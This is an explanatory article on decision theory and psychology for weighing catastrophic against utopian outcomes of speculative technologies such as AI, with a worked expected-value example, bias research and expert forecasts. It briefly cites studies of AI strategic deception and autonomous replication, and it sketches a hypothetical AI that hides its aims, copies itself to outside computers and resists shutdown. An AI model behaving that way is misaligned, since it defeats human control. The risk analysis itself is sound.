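# Weighing Worst-Case Against Best-Case Outcomes of Speculative Technologies

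## What it means to weigh a bad outcome against a good one

Weighing worst-case against best-case outcomes is a problem in decision theory and public policy. It arises when a technology might do enormous good or enormous harm and there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. The worst case and the best case are the most harmful and most beneficial outcomes that assessors take seriously. People now argue in these terms about advanced artificial intelligence more than any other technology, because it might cure diseases and multiply wealth but might also end human life. Earlier, physicists had to address the worry that a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, and nuclear engineers had to estimate the odds of reactor accidents far worse than any they had seen.

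Weighing a bad outcome against a good one always requires judging how probable each outcome is and, given that probability, how much it should count in the decision. People often answer one of these questions while thinking they have answered the other. A person can think a disaster very unlikely and still decide against the technology because of it, or think it fairly likely and go ahead.

### Outcomes, utility and expected value

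An outcome is one way things could turn out after a choice, and its probability is how likely it is, from 0% to 100%. Utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is for someone. It need not rise in proportion to money or years of life. For example, a second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first did, so it adds less utility.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of $3. No single toss pays $3, but the average over many tosses comes close to it. If outcomes are measured in utility instead of dollars, the sum is called expected utility, and the standard rule is to pick the option with the highest sum. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* shows why people need a rule of this kind. An engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced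 before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% risk of collapse, and the bridge holds. Anyone who judges only by results has to conclude that the engineer did right, but an engineer deciding beforehand can't use that standard because the result isn't known yet.

The word "risk" causes confusion here because it has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones, including the unwanted event itself, the probability of the event, and the probability multiplied by the severity. The last of these entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines. If severity is measured in deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is the same "risk" as the certainty of killing one. Many people would treat those two prospects differently, and whether they would be wrong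 to do so is still an open question.

A decision about a possible danger can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm means acting against a danger that isn't real, and a miss means failing to act against one that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft that may have a serious engine defect. Grounding a sound plane causes a delay, while flying a faulty one may kill everyone on board, so almost everyone prefers the false alarm. Scientists usually have the opposite preference in their own work, where anyone who claims a new effect has to prove it. The same evidence can therefore be too weak to establish a scientific claim but strong enough to justify grounding a plane.

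### Existential catastrophe and P(doom)

The worst case in the AI debate is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes two ways this loss could happen without extinction. Civilization could collapse and never regain the capacity for a viable future, or humans could permanently lose their influence over its direction, possibly while staying alive and materially comfortable. Both outcomes are irreversible, as extinction is. A war that killed most of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, so evidence that AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of showing that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

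P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People count different scenarios as doom, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number. Experts' stated values range from 0% to almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and some of that spread may come from people answering different questions. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three wordings. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another limited the same question to the next 100 years. The third counted only catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. A consistent person could give three different answers, with the highest for the first wording, which has neither restriction.

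### What makes a risk speculative

A technological risk is speculative when it has no past frequency, experts dispute how the harm would come about, and the harm might be irreversible. Rarity alone does not make a risk speculative. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare AI with car accidents and asteroids. A car insurer has a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to count, such as other drivers in the same city. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. For human extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a usable reference class nor a settled theory from which to deduce the odds, so estimates rest on personal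 judgement.

Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) causes human extinction by 2070. Different ways of choosing and combining the classes gave starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, even before considering arguments about AI itself. Freitas Groff still takes the exercise as grounds for concern that do not depend on speculation. That seems fair up to a point, but the range is too wide to count as a measurement of the risk.

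The mechanism is also in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical path to catastrophe as having many steps: a harmful process starts, has real effects, spreads, defeats attempts to stop it, and finally defeats recovery. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments on both sides, reports that some sceptics go further and argue that doom scenarios rest on unknown mechanisms, so assigning them any probability is invalid.

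Experiments have narrowed this dispute only a little. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, "weakly plausible". That rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, though it is easily misread as "improbable". The assessment's main criticism was that the experiments used artificial settings that may not resemble real use. The evidence also came from systems available up to mid-2025, already a generation old when the assessment appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found more experimental evidence than a year before, but still too little to determine whether today's capabilities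 would scale to loss of control. Evidence this thin leaves the probability open and gives no reason to think it is low.

Irreversibility matters because engineers normally learn from accidents, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do so. Before car airbags came into mass use around 1990, safety engineers tested them on dummies of many shapes and sizes. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers then studied the real crashes and reduced the injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show why new products need monitoring after their release.

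### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. Some can be calculated from general principles, such as the one-in-six chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. Others come from statistics, such as the share of buildings that burn down in a year. The rest are estimates, made when there is no valid basis for grouping cases together. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory, a decision so nearly unique that there are too few similar ones to provide statistics. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or deep uncertainty, when no one can assign a probability with confidence.

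John Maynard Keynes (1937) made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. His examples of uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. About such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. He added that people have to act even under uncertainty, so they behave as if they had properly added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

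Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He saw a gradation from insurance statistics to wholly unique judgements, and thought that a case with no basis of comparison at all probably never occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every real decision strictly speaking falls under uncertainty, so treating the probabilities as known is a choice to simplify. Brian Tomasik defends that choice in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*. He grants that the numbers are inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it more arbitrary to assume the worst about everything. If one pesticide looks very likely to cause cancer and another shows no such sign, he thinks it more useful to put the chances at 0.9 and 0.4 than to treat both as certain carcinogens until someone proves otherwise.

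This is a good argument for writing down rough numbers, but it doesn't make them measurements. People who distrust them can give a range instead, such as "between 10% and 40%", which is sometimes all a decision requires.

### Overestimating and overweighting

Even when a good probability is available, people can depart from it in two ways. They overestimate an event when they believe it is more probable than the evidence supports. They overweight it when they give it more influence on a choice than its believed probability would give it.

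Suppose two neighbours each face a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of a burst pipe that would cost $5,000, an expected loss of $5, and that for both of them losing $5,000 is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing $5. An insurer offers cover for $9, and both buy it. One neighbour overestimates the chance as 2 in 1,000, which would make the expected loss $10 and the policy worth its price. The other knows the chance is 1 in 1,000 but buys because he overweights the flood, which means that its influence on his choice, called its decision weight, is higher than the probability he assigns to it.

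An observer who saw only the two purchases could not tell which neighbour had overestimated the probability and which had overweighted it. The economist Nicholas Barberis (2013), in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, points out that much real behaviour has this ambiguity, including the common preference for insurance policies with low deductibles. A person can also do both. In his example, someone judges an event with a true probability of 0.001 to have a probability of 0.002, and then gives it even more weight than 0.002 when choosing. Barberis calls overestimation a mistake but is less sure that overweighting is one. More information would correct the first neighbour, but the second already has the facts right and would have to be argued out of a preference.

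### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government can build a new technology now, build it after a delay, or never build it. The technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. The values here are invented. Building now yields +100 if the technology is safe and -1000 if it is dangerous. Delaying gives up some of the benefit but leaves time for safeguards, so it yields +80 if the technology is safe and -60 if it is dangerous. Never building yields 0.

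The penalty for delay is small because of an argument Tomasik makes about transformative technology. If the technology works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, and if it goes wrong, the damage may be permanent. He also thinks this argument has a limit because less scrupulous developers might get there first, but the example leaves out such rivals.

Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous, so that 1 - p is the probability that it is safe. Then the expected values are:

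- Building now: 100(1 - p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p
- Building after a delay: 80(1 - p) - 60p = 80 - 140p
- Never building: 0

Building now and delaying are equally good when 100 - 1100p = 80 - 140p, which gives a p of about 2.1%. Delaying and never building are equally good when 80 = 140p, or a p of about 57%. Building now is therefore best when p is below 2.1%, delaying is best between the two thresholds, and never building is best above 57%.

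| Probability of danger | Build now | Build after a delay | Never build | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 78.6 | 0 | Build now |
| 3% | 67 | 75.8 | 0 | Delay |
| 10% | -10 | 66 | 0 | Delay |
| 40% | -340 | 24 | 0 | Delay |
| 60% | -560 | -4 | 0 | Never build |

The 2.1% is a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. It is low because delaying a safe technology (a false alarm) loses only 20 points, while rushing a dangerous one (a miss) loses 940 points more than delaying it would have. The break-even risk is therefore 20 / (20 + 940).

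The acceptable risk also depends on which options are considered. Without the option to delay, building now is better than never building for any p up to about 9.1%. People who considered only "build" and "don't build" would therefore accept more than four times as much risk as they would if they also considered delay, even with the same beliefs and values.

Someone who puts p at 1% and someone who puts it at 3% should make different choices, because the 2.1% threshold lies between their estimates. Someone at 10% and someone at 40% disagree far more, but both should delay. A rough range for p can therefore be enough under deep uncertainty, provided that no threshold falls inside it. The range that Freitas Groff found, from 0.01% to about 17%, would not be enough with these payoffs, because it includes 2.1%. A wrong choice loses less on average when the true p is near the threshold. Building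 now instead of delaying loses about 9 points if the true p is 3%, compared with 76 points if it is 10%.

Two people who reach opposite conclusions about a case like this may disagree about the probabilities, as in the dispute between 1% and 3%. They may instead disagree about the values of the outcomes. Changing the disaster's value from -1000 to -10,000 lowers the break-even risk for building now from 2.1% to about 0.2%. Or they may accept every number but disagree about the rule for combining them. For example, someone who compares options only by their worst outcomes would choose never to build, however small p is.

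## How people misjudge small chances and large consequences

Psychologists have found many ways in which people depart from the worked example's assumption that they take in a probability as a number and use it at face value. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, collected the errors he thought most likely to distort thinking about global disasters in a book chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. His list includes availability, the conjunction fallacy, scope neglect and the affect heuristic, all discussed below, as well as overconfidence and bystanders' habit of leaving an emergency to someone else.

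People sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, depending largely on how they learned about them. Sceptics can easily dismiss a warning by citing only the finding that people exaggerate small risks.

### How much weight a 1% chance gets

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people actually choose between gambles. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) replaced probabilities with decision weights, which they inferred from people's choices. These weights are generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities are small.

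Thirteen years later Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the weights in 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second round with a narrower range of amounts pinned down the sum that the student valued as much as the gamble. The gambles were hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman report that studies with real payoffs found the same major effects. This formula fitted the results well:

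w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 - p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and g controls how far the two differ. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median value of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%. This is 0.01^0.61, or 0.0603, divided by 1.0903. The divisor is the sum of 0.01^0.61 and 0.99^0.61 (0.0603 + 0.9939), raised to the power 1/0.61. Replacing 0.61 with 0.69 gives a weight of about 4.0% for a 1% chance of a loss.

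| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The top row explains why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance. A 1% chance of winning $200 has an expected value of $2, but the median student valued it at $10. A 1% chance of losing $400 has an expected loss of $4, but the median student would have paid $14 to avoid it. Lotteries and insurers can therefore charge more than the expected value and still find customers. *The Probability Weighting Function*, by the economist Drazen Prelec, gives the same account of why lottery tickets attract people and rare accidents worry them. Someone who reads that a speculative technology has "a 1% chance of utopia, a 1% chance of ruin" will tend to overweight both chances.

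At high probabilities the pattern reverses. The students mostly refused to gamble with a likely gain, but in 87% of their choices about losses, they gambled on a likely loss rather than accept a sure one. A government convinced that it is about to lose a technological race might therefore take a long shot it would otherwise refuse.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to count for more than a gain of the same size. The students would accept an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible gain was about twice the possible loss. Loss aversion favours caution at every probability, as long as people see the bad outcome as a loss compared with their current situation. A patient who expects to die without a new drug may not see the drug's failure as a loss.

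In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the extra weight goes to extreme outcomes, not to every unlikely one. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of a terrible loss and a separate 1% chance of a milder loss. The terrible loss gets the full weight for 1%, which is 3.97%. The milder one gets the weight for 2% minus the weight for 1%, or 6.24% - 3.97% = 2.27%. The worse loss gets almost twice the weight even though both are equally likely.

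The formula is much less useful for the probabilities that come up in arguments about particle colliders. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for its fit only between 5% and 95%, so even the 1% row is slightly outside that range. At one in a million, the formula would give a loss a weight 72 times its probability, but no one has measured such a weight. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether, so their theory can't predict how the public will react to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

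The results for ordinary gambles are solid. IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020) reports that a team asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions. On nearly every question, their answers matched those given in the 1970s.

### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, people read the odds. Outside the laboratory, they more often have to learn the odds from experience, and then the error tends to reverse.

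The standard demonstration comes from Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, who tested 100 students at the Technion in Israel in 2004. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing the button that would pay them real money. Each student faced three of six problems, and these four show the pattern:

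| Gamble and sure alternative (in points) | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

The third row resembles a technology that usually does no harm but occasionally does a lot of harm. Most people who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most people who learned from experience took it. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

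Small samples account for much of the difference. The median student pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button, and a 10% outcome has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. Across the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

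Sampling can mislead different people in opposite directions. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome. About 392 see it once or never, 285 see it the expected two times, and 323 see it more often. The split is more extreme for rarer events. If the chance is 1%, about 82% of people never see the event in 20 draws and may conclude that it doesn't happen. The other 18% see it at least once and could reasonably put the risk at 5% or more. Most people therefore end up complacent about a small risk and a minority end up alarmed, though neither group reasoned badly from what it saw.

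The students also relied more on their later draws. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This reduces the influence of rare events even in long samples, because they are seldom among the most recent draws.

Later work confirmed the gap but found it to be smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, far below the original 36. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on one measure and was considerably smaller on the other. Choosing between a new technology and doing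 without it looks like a choice between a risky option and a safe one, but only if doing without it is safe.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace the dispute to a 2006 argument that the gap comes from sampling error, meaning that people correctly weigh what they saw but saw too little. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, and that people missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of trials. But some of the gap remained after experimenters had almost entirely removed the sampling error. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, propose another explanation, that stated odds and a handful of draws justify different degrees of confidence. Someone who has read that the chance of a bad result is 10% knows more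 than someone who has seen one bad result in ten tries.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could lead doctors and patients to disagree. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child can read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, almost certainly without seeing a seizure. In the same way, someone who reads that AI has, say, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could disagree with an engineer who has worked with AI systems every day for years and never seen one.

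The engineer's experience is weaker evidence than it feels. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 61% chance of going fifty years without one. Even at 5% a year, that chance is about 8%. The fact that humans have not gone extinct is weaker evidence still, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative.

### Judging how often things happen

Weights describe how people use a probability. Researchers have separately studied whether the probabilities people believe are correct. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes and compared the answers with official statistics. In one experiment, they gave 40 people a starting figure of 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents and another 34 people a starting figure of 1,000 electrocutions.

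Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The group given the motor vehicle figure estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year, when it killed 2, and that tornadoes killed 688, when they killed 90. They put heart disease at about 26,000 deaths, when it killed 738,000. The switch from overestimation to underestimation came at about 800 deaths a year.

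People's tendency to overestimate small chances and underestimate substantial ones can't tell us how to correct their estimates of an AI catastrophe, because the direction of the error depends on the true probability. If the real chance is tiny, their estimates are probably too high, but if it is substantial, the same tendency would make them too low. Anyone who lowers an estimate because people exaggerate rare dangers has assumed that this danger is rare, which is the point in dispute.

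People who began from a starting figure of 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than people who began from 1,000. Question format has a similar effect on estimates of human extinction.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as floods and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes and asthma. They suspected newspaper coverage was responsible. The local paper reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide was 23% less frequent. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

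Textbooks have said for decades that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, but the claim has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data along with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media covered dramatic deaths out of proportion to their frequency, but only the American respondents overestimated those deaths. Across the three data sets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about 7 to 1. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than news coverage.

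Heavy press coverage of AI disasters is not good evidence that the public overestimates their probability, though Pachur allows that coverage may affect how worried people feel. If people judge risks by what has happened to those around them, they will underestimate an unprecedented danger, because nobody they know has died of it.

Insurance sales show how availability can lead people to neglect a risk when no recent example comes to mind. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) cites research showing that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance when there has been no recent flood, even though the danger from the next one hasn't changed. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then declines steadily as memories fade.

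### Detailed stories about disasters and utopias

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely, since everything in the shorter version must still happen along with the added detail. People often judge the longer version more likely anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error becomes much less common when people think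 about how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

Most accounts of what AI will do are detailed stories. In one, an AI system might hide its aims, copy itself onto outside computers, acquire a weapon and defeat every attempt to stop it. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 24% chance. The same arithmetic applies to a story in which AI discovers new drugs, regulators approve them quickly, prices fall and most people live past 100. Each story sounds at least about as likely as its least likely step, but is much less likely than that.

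People correcting the first error can easily commit the opposite one. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. A nuclear reactor can fail if any one of its essential parts fails, so the overall chance of failure may be high even when each part is very reliable. Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one happening is about 40%. Completely ruling out one of the ten lowers that to about 37%.

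Vivid stories thus inflate whichever scenario someone has bothered to describe, good or bad. They do nothing for the scenarios nobody has thought of.

### Strong feelings and small probabilities

Some people respond to a frightening outcome and barely notice how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. His examples include people who stop flying after a plane crash that they suspect was terrorism. Some of them correctly admit that the statistical risk is exceedingly small, but still give it too much weight.

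Writers on this subject usually cite an experiment about electric shocks. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* recounts that some participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless shock, while others imagined one that might cost them $20. Each said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If the amounts had been proportional to the probabilities, someone who would pay $10 to avoid the 99% chance would have paid about ten cents to avoid the 1% chance. The probability mattered far more to the people who stood to lose $20.

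The shock study is one of a set of experiments in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In another, people chose between cash and a kiss from their favourite film star, which had more emotional pull. They preferred the cash when the prizes were certain and the kiss when they were unlikely. This result failed to replicate in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries. The project's report, by Klein and a large group of collaborators, notes that the original experiment had 40 participants. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the effect in the retest was very small and in the opposite direction to the original.

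That retest did not cover the shocks, and other experiments with unpleasant outcomes have had conflicting results. *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real electric shocks and found probability weights similar to those in earlier studies with money, which suggests that dread makes little difference. *Money does not stink* used real unpleasant smells, matched to the amounts people would pay to avoid them, and found that people responded less to the probability of a smell than to the probability of losing money.

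*Valuing Money and Things* offers a simpler explanation than emotion. People can multiply $20 by 1% more easily than they can multiply a kiss or an electric shock by 1%, so they take less account of the probability when the outcome isn't a number. If that is right, calm people would make this mistake as well as frightened ones, and they would make it about both extinction and utopia, since neither has a price.

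Neglecting probability can also make people do too little. Sunstein notes that people who neglect it may treat a risk as if it did not exist, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. Hope can make people neglect probability just as fear can. Lottery players, for example, often fantasise about spending the winnings and ignore the odds. An investor excited by the thought of a cure for ageing may be making the same mistake as someone terrified of a machine takeover. Sunstein adds that most people usually do respond to large differences in probability, but much less than standard theory predicts.

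### Neglecting the size of the outcome

People can be equally insensitive to the size of an outcome, which is called scope neglect. Yudkowsky's example is a survey that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. They offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000, and $88 for 200,000.

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, explain results like this by distinguishing two ways of valuing things. People who value by calculation assign more value as the numbers rise, while those who value by feeling react to the thing itself, perhaps to the mental image of one exhausted bird, and the number has little effect on them.

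The largest number in the AI debate is the size of the future that would be lost to extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber described three outcomes to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to everyone dead. Philosophers who stress the long-term future say the second, because the survivors of an 80% catastrophe could rebuild. Most participants said the first, although they thought humanity should prevent its own extinction.

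The people who didn't find extinction uniquely bad weren't obviously wrong. They may believe that a catastrophe is bad because of the suffering and death of the people in it, and by that measure killing 80% of people does most of the harm that extinction would. But other results suggest that many had not thought about the future at all. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and still more did when the researchers told them that the survivors would go on to build a utopia.

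Extinction is bad partly because it rules out a good future, so anyone who fails to recognize how good that future could be will undervalue both the benefits of a technology and the harm of a permanent disaster. How this error affects a decision depends on the alternatives. It makes people worry too little about extinction compared with a disaster humanity could recover from, and care too little about the difference between a modest benefit and an enormous one.

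### Liking a technology

The errors described so far distort judgments of one outcome at a time, but the affect heuristic links judgments of benefits and risks. People consult their general feeling about a technology. If they like it, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues showed in 2000 that people's feelings about a technology partly shape how they judge its risks and benefits. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, for example that the benefits of nuclear power were high, and then asked about the other. People who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks, and people who read that the risks were high judged the benefits to be lower. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies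 that repeated the experiment with stricter analysis. They again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies, although one of the expected effects did not appear. This is the best-supported finding about emotion in this section.

The benefits and risks of speculative technologies probably rise together, because both come from what the technology can do. A system that can design new medicines can probably design new poisons, and an AI that can run a company could do more damage than one that can only sort email. Someone who says that AI will transform medicine and poses almost no danger, or that it is useless and will kill everyone, may have good arguments for both claims. But a single strong feeling for or against the technology would produce the same combinations.

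The affect heuristic distorts a decision more than an error about the risk alone, because it shifts the estimates of both risk and benefit in favour of the same choice. In the worked example, delay was better by about 9 points when the probability of danger was 3%. Suppose an enthusiast halves that probability to 1.5% and inflates the value of a safe technology from 100 to 150 if built now, and from 80 to 120 if delayed. Building now then looks better by about 15 points. If a person who dislikes the technology doubles the probability to 6% and halves the benefits to 50 and 40, delay looks better by 47 points. The two will find each other's position absurd, even though the choice is fairly close on the true figures.

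A partial remedy is to have different people estimate the risks and the benefits, or at least to write down one estimate before thinking about the other. Neither removes the feeling, but both make it harder for one estimate to influence the other.

### Using a bias to dismiss a warning

Prospect theory describes how people weigh stated odds when they make choices. It predicts that if a researcher says AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, listeners may react as if the number were larger. A critic who replies that people exaggerate small risks might have this theory in mind, but it is not evidence about whether the researcher's estimate is correct. Some people also defend giving extra weight to the worst case as a deliberate policy, and experiments on what people do cannot show whether they ought to do this.

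If the critic means that the researcher's estimate is too high, the evidence is mixed. Vivid scenarios and a dislike of AI could have raised it, but the lack of a disaster so far, a fondness for the technology and the many routes to disaster that nobody has described could have lowered it. To correct the estimate, the critic would have to show which of these factors influenced this researcher, and how strongly. Someone who dismisses an optimist's view as wishful thinking would have to do the same.

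At the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky warned readers to look first for factual errors in an argument. He thought that if there are none, the psychology of the person making it doesn't matter. That is right for arguments, but harder to apply to a bare probability based on personal judgement, as most estimates of AI catastrophe are. For such estimates, the research is a reason to widen the range in both directions, not to lower only the top.

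## What forecasters say about AI's dangers and benefits, and how far to trust the numbers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supplies the most detailed current forecasts of AI's possible benefits and harms. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make new forecasts every month, on questions precise enough for events to prove the forecasts wrong. The institute puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments.

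In the summer of 2026 the panel considered AI's dangers and then its benefits. For many of the questions, forecasters gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress would leave AI as only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress would have it match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert forecast for each question, which is the middle answer when all the experts' answers are put in order.

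| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

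Faster progress makes the worst outcomes more likely and the gains larger, which fits the earlier point that both come from what the technology can do.

### The panel on dangers

In the table, a catastrophe is a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million people. Humanity could recover from that, and a permanent loss of human control in which few people died would not count. The 10% figure is therefore not a P(doom), though people will probably quote it as one.

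According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster could get. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws before a larger disaster could happen.

The panel thinks smaller accidents are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

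If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

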